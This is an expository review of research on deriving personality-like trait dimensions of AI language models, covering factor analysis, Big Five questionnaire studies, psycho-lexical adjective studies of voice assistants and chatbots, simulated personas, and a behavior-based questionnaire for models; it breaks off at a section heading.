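# Finding the trait dimensions of AI systems from their own behavior

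## Trait dimensions, factor analysis and the poor fit of human scales

A trait dimension is a scale on which AI systems differ stably across tasks and occasions. For example, if one chatbot writes longer answers than another about cookery, tax law and computer code, and still does so a month later, the two differ on a dimension that could be called verbosity. Warmth and readiness to contradict the user are other possible dimensions. Researchers can take dimensions from a model of human personality and score AI systems on them, or they can work bottom-up, deriving the dimensions from data about AI systems. Most published work has taken the first approach.

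The AI systems discussed here are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a large body of text. The result, a base model, can continue almost any text in almost any voice. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, using sample conversations and human judgments about which of two answers is better. Much of what users take for a model's character comes from this second stage. An "instruction-tuned" model has been through at least part of post-training.

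A model family is the successive versions and sizes of a model from one developer, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude. Models in a family share training data and methods, so a researcher learns less about AI in general from ten models in one family than from ten models by different developers.

Researchers often score outputs with a model judge, a language model that rates or compares the outputs of other models. A judge can rate thousands of answers quickly, but its biases, such as one toward long answers, affect the scores.

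Psychologists require more of a trait than a stable difference. In *LLMs Aren't Human*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) draw six features from the psychological literature: a trait is internal to the person, lasts over time, holds across situations, distinguishes individuals, influences behavior and gives a fair summary of it. They judge that language models don't fully meet any of the six when answering human personality tests. They allow that models may have stable characteristics of another kind, such as strictness in following instructions or stylistic tendencies.

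### From the dictionary to the Big Five

The bottom-up method comes from the study of people. Its premise, the lexical hypothesis, is that the differences that matter most in people's dealings with one another become single words in their language. A dictionary is therefore a rough inventory of traits. In 1936 the psychologists Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert went through Webster's New International Dictionary and found 17,953 words that describe personality or personal behavior. They thought most of these were unfit for science, as Johnson (2017) recounts in *Big-Five Model*, an encyclopedia entry. Some 4,541 words named temporary states ("scared"), 5,226 expressed judgments of a person ("insignificant"), and 3,682 were a mix of physical features, talents and metaphors. The remaining 4,504 described stable traits, such as "sociable" and "aggressive".

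A rater can't reasonably judge 4,504 words, so in the 1940s Raymond Cattell sorted them into groups of near-synonyms (171 in most of his publications) and asked acquaintances of 100 adults to rate those adults on each group. His team calculated the correlations on mechanical adding machines and searched the table by eye for large ones. Cattell eventually reduced the groups to 35, ran a factor analysis and obtained 12 factors. Two Air Force psychologists, Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal, later reanalyzed some of his ratings together with new ones and found the same five factors in all eight of their data sets. Warren Norman replicated the five factors with students but then doubted that they were complete, so he went back to the dictionary and ended with 1,431 words that students could understand.

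Lewis Goldberg had students rate themselves on Norman's words and some others. Most earlier subjects had been rated by people who knew them. *Developing a Personality Model for Speech-based Conversational Agents Using the Psycholexical Approach* (Völkel, Schoedel and colleagues, 2020) puts Goldberg's merged list at 1,710 adjectives. Goldberg later cut it to 339 by dropping synonyms and words that were difficult, ambiguous or slang. He found the five factors again and in 1981 coined the name "big five" for them, although he preferred a three-factor alternative at the time. The five factors are openness (curiosity, creativity, artistic interest), conscientiousness (order, care, reliability), extraversion (sociability, energy, assertiveness), agreeableness (kindness, trust, cooperation) and neuroticism (anxiety, low mood, sensitivity to stress).

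Two qualifications matter when applying the method to AI systems. Goldberg's *The Structure of Phenotypic Personality Traits* (1993) places the five factors near the top of a hierarchy, above many narrower traits and below only general evaluation, the difference between good and bad. The number of factors also depends partly on the language studied. Early studies in English, Dutch and German found the Big Five, but Saucier's *Recurrent Personality Dimensions in Inclusive Lexical Studies* (2009) notes that work on Hungarian, Italian and French pointed to six factors.

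### How factor analysis works

Suppose that people rate a hundred chatbots on six descriptors. The ratings yield fifteen correlations, one for each pair of descriptors. Chatbots that score high on "warm" tend to score high on "friendly", and "wordy" goes with "detailed", while warmth and wordiness are unrelated. Factor analysis explains such a pattern by a few unobserved dimensions, the factors. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, write the model as X = λW + ε. The observed ratings X equal the factors W multiplied by a table of loadings λ, plus a term ε for everything else that affects the ratings. If the researcher has put all measures and factors on a standard scale and the factors are uncorrelated, a loading is simply the correlation between a descriptor and a factor. The loadings might look like this:

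| Descriptor | Factor 1 | Factor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| warm | .8 | 0 |
| friendly | .7 | 0 |
| encouraging | .6 | 0 |
| wordy | 0 | .9 |
| detailed | 0 | .7 |
| repetitive | 0 | .5 |

The predicted correlation between two descriptors is the product of their loadings on each factor, summed over the factors. "Warm" and "friendly" should correlate at .8 × .7 + 0 × 0 = .56, "warm" and "encouraging" at .48, and "warm" and "wordy" at 0. A real analysis goes the other way, finding the loadings that best reproduce the fifteen observed correlations. The square of a loading is the share of a descriptor's variance that the factor accounts for, which is 64% for "warm" and 36% for "encouraging". The rest is specific to that word or is noise. The researcher has to name the factors, so "warmth" is an interpretation of the words that load on factor 1.

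Many other sets of loadings would fit the same correlations equally well. The two factors can be pictured as the axes of a graph, with the descriptors as points on it. If both axes are turned by 45 degrees, "warm" loads .57 on one factor and −.57 on the other, "friendly" .49 and −.49, and "wordy" .64 on both. The predicted correlation between "warm" and "friendly" is still .56, but the factors are much harder to interpret, because the first now mixes all six descriptors and the second contrasts the wordy ones with the warm ones. Researchers therefore rotate the axes toward simple structure, in which each measure loads strongly on one factor and hardly at all on the others. Varimax, a common method, keeps the factors uncorrelated (orthogonal), while oblique methods let them correlate. If the two factors correlate at .3, "warm" and "wordy" should correlate at .8 × .3 × .9, or about .22. The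 choice of method affects the results. Cattell used an oblique rotation when he got 12 factors, and Tupes and Christal used an orthogonal one when they got five.

The researcher also has to decide how many factors to keep. Each factor has an eigenvalue, the amount of variance it accounts for, where a single measure has a variance of 1. In the example, the two largest eigenvalues are 1.98 and 1.96, and the other four are below .7. An old rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, but this keeps too many, because chance correlations push some eigenvalues above 1 even when the measures have nothing in common. Parallel analysis is stricter. The researcher generates many tables of random numbers with as many subjects and measures as the real data, and computes their eigenvalues. She keeps the first real factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds the average of the largest eigenvalues from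 the random tables, or their 95th percentile for a stricter test. She then compares the second factor with the second-largest random eigenvalues, and so on. This is important for AI systems because samples of models are small. With twenty models and fifty measures, chance alone produces many eigenvalues above 1.

To check whether two studies have found the same factor, researchers compare its loadings in both by Tucker's congruence coefficient:

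φ = Σ xᵢyᵢ / √(Σ xᵢ² · Σ yᵢ²)

Here xᵢ is the loading of measure i in one study and yᵢ is its loading in the other. The coefficient is 1 when the two columns of loadings are proportional. If a second study of the six descriptors found a factor with loadings of .7, .7, .5, .1, 0 and .1, its congruence with factor 1 would be .99. By a common convention, values of .95 and above mean that the factors are practically the same, and values from .85 to .94 mean that they are fairly similar. These thresholds have to be high because the formula does not subtract the average loading. Even a factor on which all six descriptors load .5, which reflects only general approval, has a congruence of .70 with factor 1.

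The method described so far is exploratory factor analysis, which looks for a structure in the data. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher specifies beforehand which items belong to which factor, then measures how closely that structure reproduces the data (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024, *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*). Tests of whether a human questionnaire suits language models use both methods.

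### What goes in, and what varies

A factor analysis can find only the dimensions that its measures cover. Without "wordy", "detailed" and "repetitive", the example would have only one factor. Peabody and Goldberg (1989) treat the selection of variables as by far the most important influence on any factor structure. For example, Norman named the fifth human factor Culture, and Goldberg later traced that label to Cattell, who had replaced the words about intellect with an intelligence test. Goldberg renamed the factor Intellect.

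Factor analysis also needs variation, which in studies of AI can come from different sources. If a hundred people rate one chatbot, the factors describe how impressions differ from person to person. If one model answers a questionnaire a hundred times, each time as a different invented person, or persona, the factors describe how that model portrays differences between people. Only a sample of different models can show how models differ from each other, and such samples are hard to enlarge. Sühr and colleagues point out that nobody has settled whether a language model corresponds to an individual or to a population from which each prompt draws one individual. Studies that appear to contradict each other often rest on different answers to this question.

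### Self-report, observer rating and behavioral record

Evidence about traits comes from self-reports, observer ratings and behavioral records. A self-report is a model's answers to questions about itself, usually on a questionnaire. An observer rating is a judgment of a model's behavior by a person or another model. A behavioral record is a log or text of what the model did. Researchers score it without asking anyone for an overall impression, for example by counting the words per answer or the model's requests for permission before deleting a file.

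Each kind of evidence has different weaknesses, which psychologists encountered long before language models existed. Tupes and Christal collected peer ratings because they feared that pilots could fake self-reports. The Air Force then declined to select pilots by peer ratings because it feared that peers would adjust their ratings to improve their own chances. Records avoid both problems, but they depend on what the researcher decides to count and on whether the task gave the trait an occasion to show. Because the weaknesses differ, a dimension that appears in more than one kind of evidence deserves more trust. In language models, different kinds of evidence can conflict badly. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung et al., 2026) compared models' scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality with their behavior in practical tasks. The scores did not match the behavior,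 and some correlated negatively with it.

### Tests of the Big Five on language models

The early evidence against human scales comes from models that are now old, namely GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Sühr and colleagues found that all three tended to agree with both statements in opposite pairs, such as "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted". For GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 this tendency was far outside the usual range among about a million human respondents, and for GPT-4 it was stronger than in 89% of them. They also gave each model the BFI-2, a 60-item Big Five questionnaire, under 100 personas. In human samples each item loads mainly on its own trait, but none of the three models produced that pattern, and confirmatory factor analysis showed a poor fit. Cronbach's alpha, the standard measure of reliability, was still acceptable throughout and reached .94 for Llama 2. Alpha rises as the items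 of a scale correlate more strongly with one another, but a high value does not show that they measure the intended trait.

A six-factor questionnaire also worked poorly on GPT models. Peereboom and colleagues collected about 400 sets of answers from each of three models, varying only the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. One model gave the same answer to some items every time, which made factor analysis impossible. Confirmatory factor analysis failed for the other two models. It did run on answers from 365 people, though the fit was mediocre.

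Both studies examined variation within single models, while two large studies from the summer of 2026 compared many models. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, first checked whether Big Five items describe anything that a language model could do. The original human items failed this check, but reworded ones passed. The researchers then gave the best of five inventories to 244 models from 49 families. Differences between models made up only 3% of the variance in scores. Four of the five traits merged into one factor, with correlations of .92 or higher. Comparing base models with their instruction-tuned versions suggested that post-training pushes models toward socially desirable answers. The merged factor looks much like Goldberg's general evaluation, a single scale from bad to good that he placed above the Big Five.

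Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, asked what the remaining differences consist of. They tested 56 instruction-tuned models, 46 of them open and 10 proprietary, on the IPIP-NEO-300, a 300-item Big Five inventory, and on a battery of questionnaires and tasks about risk. Their method turns on reverse-keyed items. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is a forward item and "I keep my cool" a reverse one. They model the answer of respondent i to item j as

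xᵢⱼ = m + kⱼ(θᵢ − m) + bᵢ + εᵢⱼ

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ the trait, b a bias toward one end of the scale whatever the item says, and ε noise. The sign k is +1 for forward items and −1 for reverse ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, a nervous respondent without bias (θ = 4, b = 0) averages 4 on the forward items and 2 on the reverse ones. A respondent of middling nerves who favors high numbers (θ = 3, b = 1) averages 4 on both. Across many respondents, then, differences in the trait drive the two averages apart, and differences in bias move them together. If ρ is the correlation between the two averages, bias accounts for a share of (1 + ρ)/2 of the variance that trait and bias produce between respondents.

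Among 20,993 people, the correlation for neuroticism was −.82, which puts the share of bias at 9%. Among the 56 models it was +.68, a share of 84%. Across all five traits, the share ranged from 9 to 16% in people and from 81 to 90% in models. Five models had given the same number to every item, but the correlations stayed positive without them. Larger open models showed only slightly less bias than small ones. The proprietary models, including GPT-5.4, showed less bias, and on agreeableness and conscientiousness they were no more biased than the median person. The bias figure is a share of the variation between models, so it can be high because bias is strong or because the models hardly differ in the trait. Zierahn and colleagues found low variance, which suggests that the second reason contributes.

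Across 29 scales and tasks, models appeared less consistent as the proportion of reverse-keyed items rose (r = −.95, against −.41 in people). Alpha ranged from .85 to .96 where nearly all items were keyed in the same direction, but consistency fell to about zero on balanced instruments. A researcher could thus change a model's apparent personality by choosing different items from the same questionnaire. Some models favored high answers and others low ones, so a general tendency to please the user does not explain the bias. Meyer and colleagues do not conclude that models have no dispositions. Many items, such as "I like to go to parties", presuppose a body or a social life, and an instrument made for models might work better.

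The main opposing result comes from Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, published in 2025 in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits in large language models*. They gave the same 300-item inventory to 18 models. Each model answered under 1,250 combinations of a short biography ("I like to remodel homes"), an instruction and a wording of the answer scale. Base models did badly, but the larger instruction-tuned models had highly reliable scores that agreed with those from a second Big Five questionnaire. The average correlation was .90 for both GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B, a Google model. Scores also related to other tests much as they do in people, with higher agreeableness going with lower reported aggression. In a cautious exploratory factor analysis, more than 72%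 of the items loaded on the expected factor for those two models, and fewer than 45% did for some weaker ones.

This conflicts less with the 2026 studies than it seems to. Serapio-García and colleagues varied the persona within each model, and their reliability figures show that a capable model's answers to related items change together when the persona changes. Meyer and colleagues gave no persona and asked how models differ in their default state. A model can portray both an extravert and a recluse coherently without differing from other models in its default extraversion. The conflict with Sühr and colleagues is more direct, because they also used personas. Both teams tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and the largest Llama 2 chat model, so the choice of models does not explain it. However, they used different questionnaires and different standards of proof. Sühr and colleagues required the answers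 to show the five-factor structure and dismissed good reliability figures without it. Serapio-García and colleagues relied on reliability and correlations between tests, and used factor analysis only as a secondary check.

Two more studies from late 2026 defend questionnaire profiles on the grounds that they are stable. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) reports that model identity explains substantial variation in the answers, and that the profiles persist when the questionnaire is repeated, though less well across languages. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) also finds coherent and relatively stable profiles. But stability alone doesn't show that the profiles measure traits. Meyer and colleagues found that each model's response bias is also stable, at least within one type of instrument, so a model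 could be recognizable by its answers without differing from others in neuroticism or any other trait the questionnaire is meant to measure.

Alternatives to human scales can be more or less bottom-up. An exploratory factor analysis of a model's answers to the BFI-2 derives the factors from data about AI but keeps items that psychologists wrote for people. No item mentions refusals or answer length, so no factor for them can emerge. Questionnaires with items about model behavior remove that limit, although researchers still decide what to ask. Studies that begin with the adjectives people use for chatbots are more bottom-up, because they take much of the item pool, as well as the factors, from data about AI.

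## Adjectives people use for chatbots and the factors behind them

The psycho-lexical method, which led to the Big Five, collects adjectives, gathers ratings on them, and derives factors from the ratings. In 2020, two years before ChatGPT, Völkel and colleagues applied it to voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa, which mostly carried out short spoken commands. Designers wanted to give these products a personality but had only human trait models to work from. Those models lacked some of the words users had chosen in earlier studies, such as "robotic" for chatbots and "technical" and "logical" for voice assistants.

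### Collecting the words

Dictionary adjectives were made to describe people, so the researchers collected adjectives from chatbot users instead. In an online survey, 135 people each gave five adjectives for an assistant of their choice. They gave 228 different adjectives, more than two thirds of which were mentioned by only one participant each. The most common was "helpful", given by 34% of participants, followed by "friendly" (24%) and "funny" (19%).

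In a laboratory, 30 people then used Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant for seven tasks each, such as sending a message or asking for a joke. They practiced by describing a friend or relative, and described each assistant's personality in an interview after using it. The interviews yielded 176 adjectives. Nine in ten participants said "helpful", and a third said "unpleasant".

The last source was 30,000 reviews from Google's US app store, 10,000 each for Google Assistant, Alexa and Microsoft's Cortana. Software extracted the adjectives and adverbs. For each word, two researchers then read reviews containing it, usually no more than twenty, to decide whether the word described the assistant or something else, such as the user's anger. They kept 383 adjectives, including "clunky", "laggy", "magical" and "temperamental".

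The three lists together held 626 different adjectives, of which 493 came from only one source and 28 from all three. A fourth source would probably have added many more. Adding Goldberg's 339 adjectives for people brought the total to 870. These totals imply that only 95 of Goldberg's words were already on the lists, so most of the standard vocabulary for human character was missing from the descriptions of assistants.

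To shorten the list, the researchers removed slang, difficult or ambiguous words, and words of plain praise or abuse such as "awesome" and "crappy". They also removed words for an assistant's effect on the user, which ruled out "boring" but not "bored". They kept only the positive word from each pair of opposites, such as "honest" rather than "dishonest". A program then grouped the remaining 592 words by thesaurus entries, and the researchers chose one common, unambiguous word from each group of synonyms. After a last check by hand, 349 adjectives remained.

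### Ten factors for voice assistants

The raters were 744 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each rated the assistant they had used most on all 349 adjectives, using a four-point scale from "untypical" to "typical". Of the raters, 41% rated Google Assistant, 33% Alexa and 26% Siri. Völkel and colleagues extracted ten factors, the number suggested by the empirical Kaiser criterion, a refinement of the eigenvalue rule that allows for chance correlations. After an oblique rotation, the ten factors accounted for 49% of the variance in the ratings.

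| Factor | Sample adjectives and loadings |
|---|---|
| Confrontational | abusive (.71), deceitful (.69), combative (.65), condescending (.54) |
| Dysfunctional | lazy (.71), moody (.65), inoperable (.57), forgetful (.57) |
| Serviceable | informative (.56), capable (.56), accurate (.55), convenient (.54) |
| Unstable | nervous (.56), depressive (.54), rude (.54), easy-to-use (−.47) |
| Approachable | peaceful (.64), easy-going (.62), gentle (.61), respectful (.53) |
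| Social-Entertaining | humorous (.69), funny (.66), playful (.57), chatty (.45) |
| Social-Inclined | agreeable (.51), willing (.46), kind (.42), friendly (.37) |
| Social-Assisting | pragmatic (.61), scrupulous (.57), diplomatic (.46), discreet (.36) |
| Self-Conscious | assertive (.45), creative (.42), proud (.39), introspective (.36) |
| Artificial | synthetic (.50), robotic (.49), intrusive (.48), monotonous (.43) |

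Parts of the Big Five are recognizable in these factors. Words for agreeableness are spread over Approachable, Social-Inclined and Social-Assisting, perhaps because an assistant's job is to be obliging. Unstable resembles neuroticism. The words in Self-Conscious suggest a being with thoughts and ambitions of its own, and have little to do with embarrassment.

The Artificial factor has no counterpart among human traits, because people don't usually describe each other as synthetic. Besides describing a mechanical voice, its adjectives suggest worries about surveillance ("invasive", .44, and "monitoring", .39) and disappointment ("gimmicky", .44, and "fake", .42). The factor is almost unrelated to Serviceable (−.03), Approachable (.01) and Social-Entertaining (−.04), so raters who found an assistant artificial were about as likely as others to find it useful, pleasant or funny. Artificiality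 is therefore not just the absence of warmth, which would have made the last two correlations strongly negative.

The Serviceable factor partly corresponds to human conscientiousness. As the researchers point out, "thorough" (.52), "organized" (.49) and "dependable" (.48) would all fit that trait. But the factor also includes "user-friendly" (.50), "responsive" (.52) and "functional" (.56), which describe a product. The Dysfunctional factor also mixes the two kinds of word, with "inoperable" and "dead" next to "lazy" and "moody". Raters seem to have judged how well the assistant worked and how it behaved toward them largely together.

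Some of the factor names are not fully supported by the adjectives that load on them. Confrontational is meant to capture active hostility, but "incomprehensible" (.64), "messy" (.60) and "clunky" (.54) also load on it. The researchers invite readers to interpret the factors themselves. They also note that 86 of the 349 adjectives did not clearly belong to any one factor, and that most of the factors are plainly good or bad. The three most unfavorable factors correlate with one another at .28 to .64, which suggests that much of the structure reflects approval and disapproval.

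### Three assistants cannot differ in ten ways

These ratings vary both because the assistants differ and because the raters do. If all 744 people had rated only Siri, those whose requests it usually understood would have called it informative, capable and accurate, and the others would have called it none of these. A Serviceable factor would have appeared even though the study included only one assistant.

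Real differences between the three assistants can explain some of the variation in ratings, but their averages can differ along at most two dimensions. Each assistant's average ratings on the 349 adjectives form one point in a 349-dimensional space, and three points always lie in a plane. In general, k subjects can differ on at most k − 1 independent dimensions, however many adjectives the researchers use. At least eight of the ten factors must therefore involve disagreement among people who rated the same assistant. Cattell, in contrast, started from ratings of 100 different adults.

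Some of that disagreement may reflect real differences in how the assistants behaved. One owner might mainly play music while another asks factual questions, or an assistant might handle a particular accent badly, so people rating the same product would have seen different behavior. Other raters may have had the same experience but judged it by different standards. People may also have differed in how they filled in the form, which can produce factors that don't correspond to any trait of the assistants.

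For example, almost everyone should find "abusive" and "reckless" untypical of a voice assistant. Suppose 95% of raters give both words the lowest score, 1, and the other 5% click at random between 1 and 4. The careless raters average 2.5 on each word, so the two words correlate at .63 even though no rater saw any connection between them. Loadings of about .7 on words that hardly anyone would seriously apply to Siri are therefore somewhat suspect.

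To guard against careless answers, Völkel and colleagues recruited workers with good records, included attention checks, and excluded anyone who missed more than a quarter of the checks or finished in under eight minutes. Still, participants took 17 minutes on average, less than three seconds per adjective. The correlations between factors are also consistent with a habit of rating everything high or everything low. Of the 45 correlations, 35 are positive, including the one between Social-Assisting and Confrontational (.27). Serviceable and Dysfunctional, which should be near opposites, correlate at only −.21. Pairs of opposite adjectives would have helped detect this habit, but the team had removed one word from each pair. Meyer and colleagues later used reverse-keyed items for this purpose. Careless answering can't explain everything, though, because it would tend to merge all the unlikely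 insults into one factor, and the analysis found three.

Kovačević and colleagues (2024) applied the method to a chatbot built on GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. They collected 147 descriptors from 86 people who had used the chatbot for three weeks, and 425 new participants rated them. Three weeks of open conversation give people far more to describe than seven commands do, and the words come from users of a language model. But the study covered only one chatbot, so by the rule above none of the factors can describe differences between chatbots. They describe differences in how people saw this chatbot and in the conversations they based their views on.

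To find how AI systems differ, researchers need many systems and several raters for each. They would average the ratings of each system and factor-analyze the averages, so that the differences between raters largely cancel out. How many raters they need depends on how much of the variance lies between systems. The reliability of an average over n raters is

R = nσₘ² / (nσₘ² + σₑ²)

where σₘ² is the variance between systems and σₑ² the variance between ratings of the same system. If systems account for 10% of the variance in single ratings, ten raters per system give a reliability of .53 and fifty give .85. The share could well be smaller. Zierahn and colleagues found that only 3% of the variance in their questionnaire scores lay between models. If the same were true of adjective ratings, it would take about 130 raters per model to reach .80.

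More raters can't make up for having too few systems. With twenty models, two unrelated adjectives will correlate at .3 or more, in either direction, about one time in five. A list of 349 adjectives has 60,726 pairs, so about 12,000 of them would correlate that strongly by chance.

### Interviews with language models

*Identifying Personality Factors in Large Language Models using a Psycho-Lexical Approach* uses ratings of recorded behavior rather than of products that people remember using. The researchers held interview-like conversations with various language models, had the models' behavior rated on adjectives, and extracted five factors that they describe as stable: Antagonism, Spirit, Conscientiousness, Negative Introversion and Simple-Mindedness. They call this the first psycho-lexical analysis of machine personality, although the earlier work on voice assistants used the same method.

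Rating recorded conversations is an improvement on rating from memory, because several raters can judge the same specific answers. The vocabulary is a step back, because the adjectives are those commonly used for human personality. Without words like "robotic", "user-friendly" or "laggy", a factor such as Artificial or Serviceable has little chance of appearing. The five factors are unlike the Big Five, but this cannot show that words for human personality are enough to describe a language model.

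Judging by the names alone, Antagonism could be the low end of agreeableness and could also be related to Confrontational. Among voice assistants, "simple-minded" loaded on Artificial (.41). Similar names are weak evidence, and researchers can compare loadings only for adjectives that both studies used.

How much we can learn about models from the five factors depends on the sample, which the researchers describe as "various LLMs (N = 400)". If this means 400 distinct models, the sample is larger than in most human studies of the 1940s, and the factors could describe differences between AI systems. If it means 400 conversations with fewer models, much of the variation could come from the questions or the instructions given to the models.

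OwnYourAI's *Ality?*, a consultancy's summary of a research plan, describes a closely related proposal that relies on such instructions and uses 333 adjectives adapted from Goldberg's list. The researchers would give language models short persona descriptions, question them with several kinds of prompt, and ask people to rate the answers. The personas are meant to create variation, and the researchers plan to write them without building in human traits, so that the factors don't simply reproduce the researchers' own categories.

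Neutral personas are hard to write. A description that mentions no trait can still suggest one, because a model's training text contains many stereotypes of, for example, librarians and drill sergeants. Even with perfectly neutral personas, default assistants may hardly differ on the resulting factors. Suppose that personas vary in antagonism with a standard deviation of 1, and that everything else affecting the word "rude" adds a variance of .5. Antagonism then accounts for 1/1.5, or 67%, of the variance in "rude". Post-training pushes nearly all assistants toward politeness, so without personas the standard deviation might be only .2. Antagonism's share would then fall to .04/.54, or 7%, and a factor analysis of default models could easily miss it.

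Personas are still worth studying because companies give assistants characters, users ask for role play, and people who try to get around a model's safeguards often assign it a role. OwnYourAI lists persuasion, trust and deception among the uses of the research. For these purposes, the range of characters a model can take on may matter more than its default manner. But a score within that range describes the combination of a model and a persona.

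### When a model does the rating

The proposal calls for human raters because language models have learned from ordinary text which trait words go together, and this knowledge alone can produce factors in a model judge's ratings. Human raters would cost much more than a model judge, since scoring 400 interviews on 333 adjectives takes 133,200 ratings even with one rater per interview.

*Deep Lexical Hypothesis* (2022) recovered a good part of the human trait structure from language models rather than from ratings of people. It used the models to obtain correlations between trait adjectives, and compared the resulting factors with those from surveys of people. Three factors matched with coefficients of .89, .79 and .79, though only the first passes the usual threshold of .85 for a fair similarity. Neuroticism and openness emerged weakly and inconsistently. The overall result held for different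 word lists, including Goldberg's 1,710 terms and the 18,000 or so of Allport and Odbert.

*Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models* reaches a similar result with a different method. It builds a table of the log-probabilities that a model assigns to trait adjectives as possible next words, then reduces the table to a few underlying dimensions with singular value decomposition, a relative of factor analysis. The analysis recovers all of the Big Five.

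Trait words also express general approval or disapproval. *The general factor of personality (GFP) in natural language* (2025) used language models to analyze three sets of trait words from classic lexical studies. It found a general factor running from socially undesirable to desirable traits, which correlated at .86 with a general factor from the original research.

A model judge that rates the speaker in an interview as kind may also score "warm" and "patient" high because these words usually accompany "kind", even if the interview contains no sign of patience. If this happened across 400 interviews, the three words would form a factor. A judge that has learned which traits people expect to find together could therefore produce the Big Five, or a single scale from good to bad, from almost any set of texts.

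Human raters do this too. They know that kind people are usually warm, and the 744 raters of voice assistants had little else to go on when deciding whether Alexa was "scrupulous". Shared meaning may also account for part of the Artificial factor, since "synthetic", "artificial", "robotic" and "mechanic" are near-synonyms. It explains less well why the factor also includes "intrusive" and "monitoring", which mean something different. Raters probably connected these words with the others through experience with devices that listen.

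One check is to remove the trait-relevant passages from the interviews before the judge rates them. If ratings of "patient" and "kind" still correlate as strongly as before, the correlation comes from the judge's association between the two words. Another check is to have a different judge rate each adjective, so that no judge's rating of one adjective can influence its rating of another.

Researchers have also used language models to carry out part of the method. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the psycho-lexical approach to values instead of personality traits, and uses language models to get around the limits of dictionaries and manual sorting. This saves labor, but the way a model groups words then affects an earlier stage of the analysis.

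### Simulated people

In *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations*, Mercer, Martin and Swatton (2025) used GPT-4 as both subject and rater. They reran a 2004 study by Michael Ashton, Kibeom Lee and Lewis Goldberg, in which 310 people rated themselves on 1,710 adjectives, but replaced the people with 310 personas played by GPT-4. The 2004 study supported HEXACO, a human trait model with six factors: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. Mercer's team wanted to learn whether such personas could stand in for human participants in social research, so the factors were not meant to describe GPT-4 as an assistant.

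GPT-4 first wrote a biography for each persona, with a name, age, occupation, hobbies and some facts about personality. The occupations followed the 2021 census of England and Wales. Each persona then rated itself on every adjective on a nine-point scale and explained each rating. As in the original study, the researchers standardized the answers between and within personas to remove differences in how personas used the scale.

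The researchers dropped seven adjectives because all 310 personas gave the same answer for each: "adulterous", "flammable", "homicidal", "illiterate", "lewd", "murderous" and "sadistic". No persona presented itself as villainous, and the researchers suspect that safety training produced the uniform answers.

With six factors, as in HEXACO, the analysis produced Dishonesty, Introversion, Unconventionality, Dominance, Disagreeableness and Provincial. Together they explained 19.7% of the variance, compared with 20.2% for the human data. Dishonesty, Introversion and Disagreeableness had reliabilities (Cronbach's alpha) of .91 to .97 and corresponded to the low ends of three HEXACO factors. The other three had negative alphas, down to −.47. Alpha is negative when the items of a scale correlate negatively on average. This can happen when a factor contrasts words like "bold" with words like "timid"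 and the researcher adds up the scores without reversing one set. Mercer and colleagues attribute the negative values to problematic groupings of adjectives, so the values do not prove that the three factors are meaningless.

Even the better factors matched the human factors only loosely. The team compared the thirty strongest words of each factor with those of the human factors, using an overlap index on which identical lists score 1. The best match, for agreeableness, scored .15. Conscientiousness and emotionality were missing from the six factors. Both appeared when the team extracted seven factors, and the additional one contrasted bold and adventurous personas with soft-spoken and leisurely ones. The seventh factor in the human study was religiosity.

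The personas were also too consistent. Their highest loading was .91, compared with .66 among the 310 people. A real person may be reserved at work and loud at football matches, or claim to be tidy but admit to being late. GPT-4 appears to have worked from stereotypes, so a persona it made shy was shy on every related adjective. The personality profiles changed when the researchers tried other models, so the choice of model affects the simulated population. Mercer's team treated this as a limitation, because a simulated public should not depend on which company supplies the model. A comparison of models could instead use the differences as data, for instance by giving each model the same biographies and measuring how its portrayals differ from the average.

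## Questionnaires about model behavior and whether the answers match it

A questionnaire written for language models can cover refusals, disclaimers and answer length, which human inventories leave out. It can also help explain why Big Five scores are so weakly related to what models do. Either models describe themselves badly, or human traits are the wrong thing to ask them about. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tries to distinguish between these explanations. It uses new items about model behavior, derives factors from the answers, and compares each model's scores with its behavior in chat.

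### Writing items for language models

Contreras began with 12 kinds of behavior that researchers in alignment, safety and evaluation describe as varying between models and depending on post-training. They were agreement with the user, compliance with instructions, confidence, refusal, verbosity, hedging, originality, dwelling on worst cases, apologizing, volunteering extra help, warmth, and talk about the model's own views and identity. The list only guided how the items were written, and the factor analysis could regroup them in any way, but a trait outside these 12 areas could not appear.

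Each area has 20 direct statements, which a model rates from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One verbosity statement is "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". About half of the statements are reverse-keyed, such as "I match the length of my response to the complexity of the question". Each area also has five scenarios, in which the model picks one of four possible responses to a user. That makes 240 direct statements and 60 scenarios in total.

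The statements describe tendencies ("I tend to") rather than feelings. They avoid "always" and "never", which produce the same answer from every model. They also avoid self-critical wording. For example, models all deny doing anything "unnecessarily", so an item on excessive refusal instead mentions declining requests that others might consider acceptable.

The sample was 25 models from 17 developers, all available in early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model answered each item 30 times, each time in a new conversation. The models also took a 44-item Big Five questionnaire on the same five-point scale, so that the answer format could not cause a difference between the two instruments. Of about 258,000 answers, 99.96% were usable. Each model's average answers were very stable, and factor scores from the first 15 runs correlated at .965 or more with those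 from the last 15.

### Five factors from 240 statements

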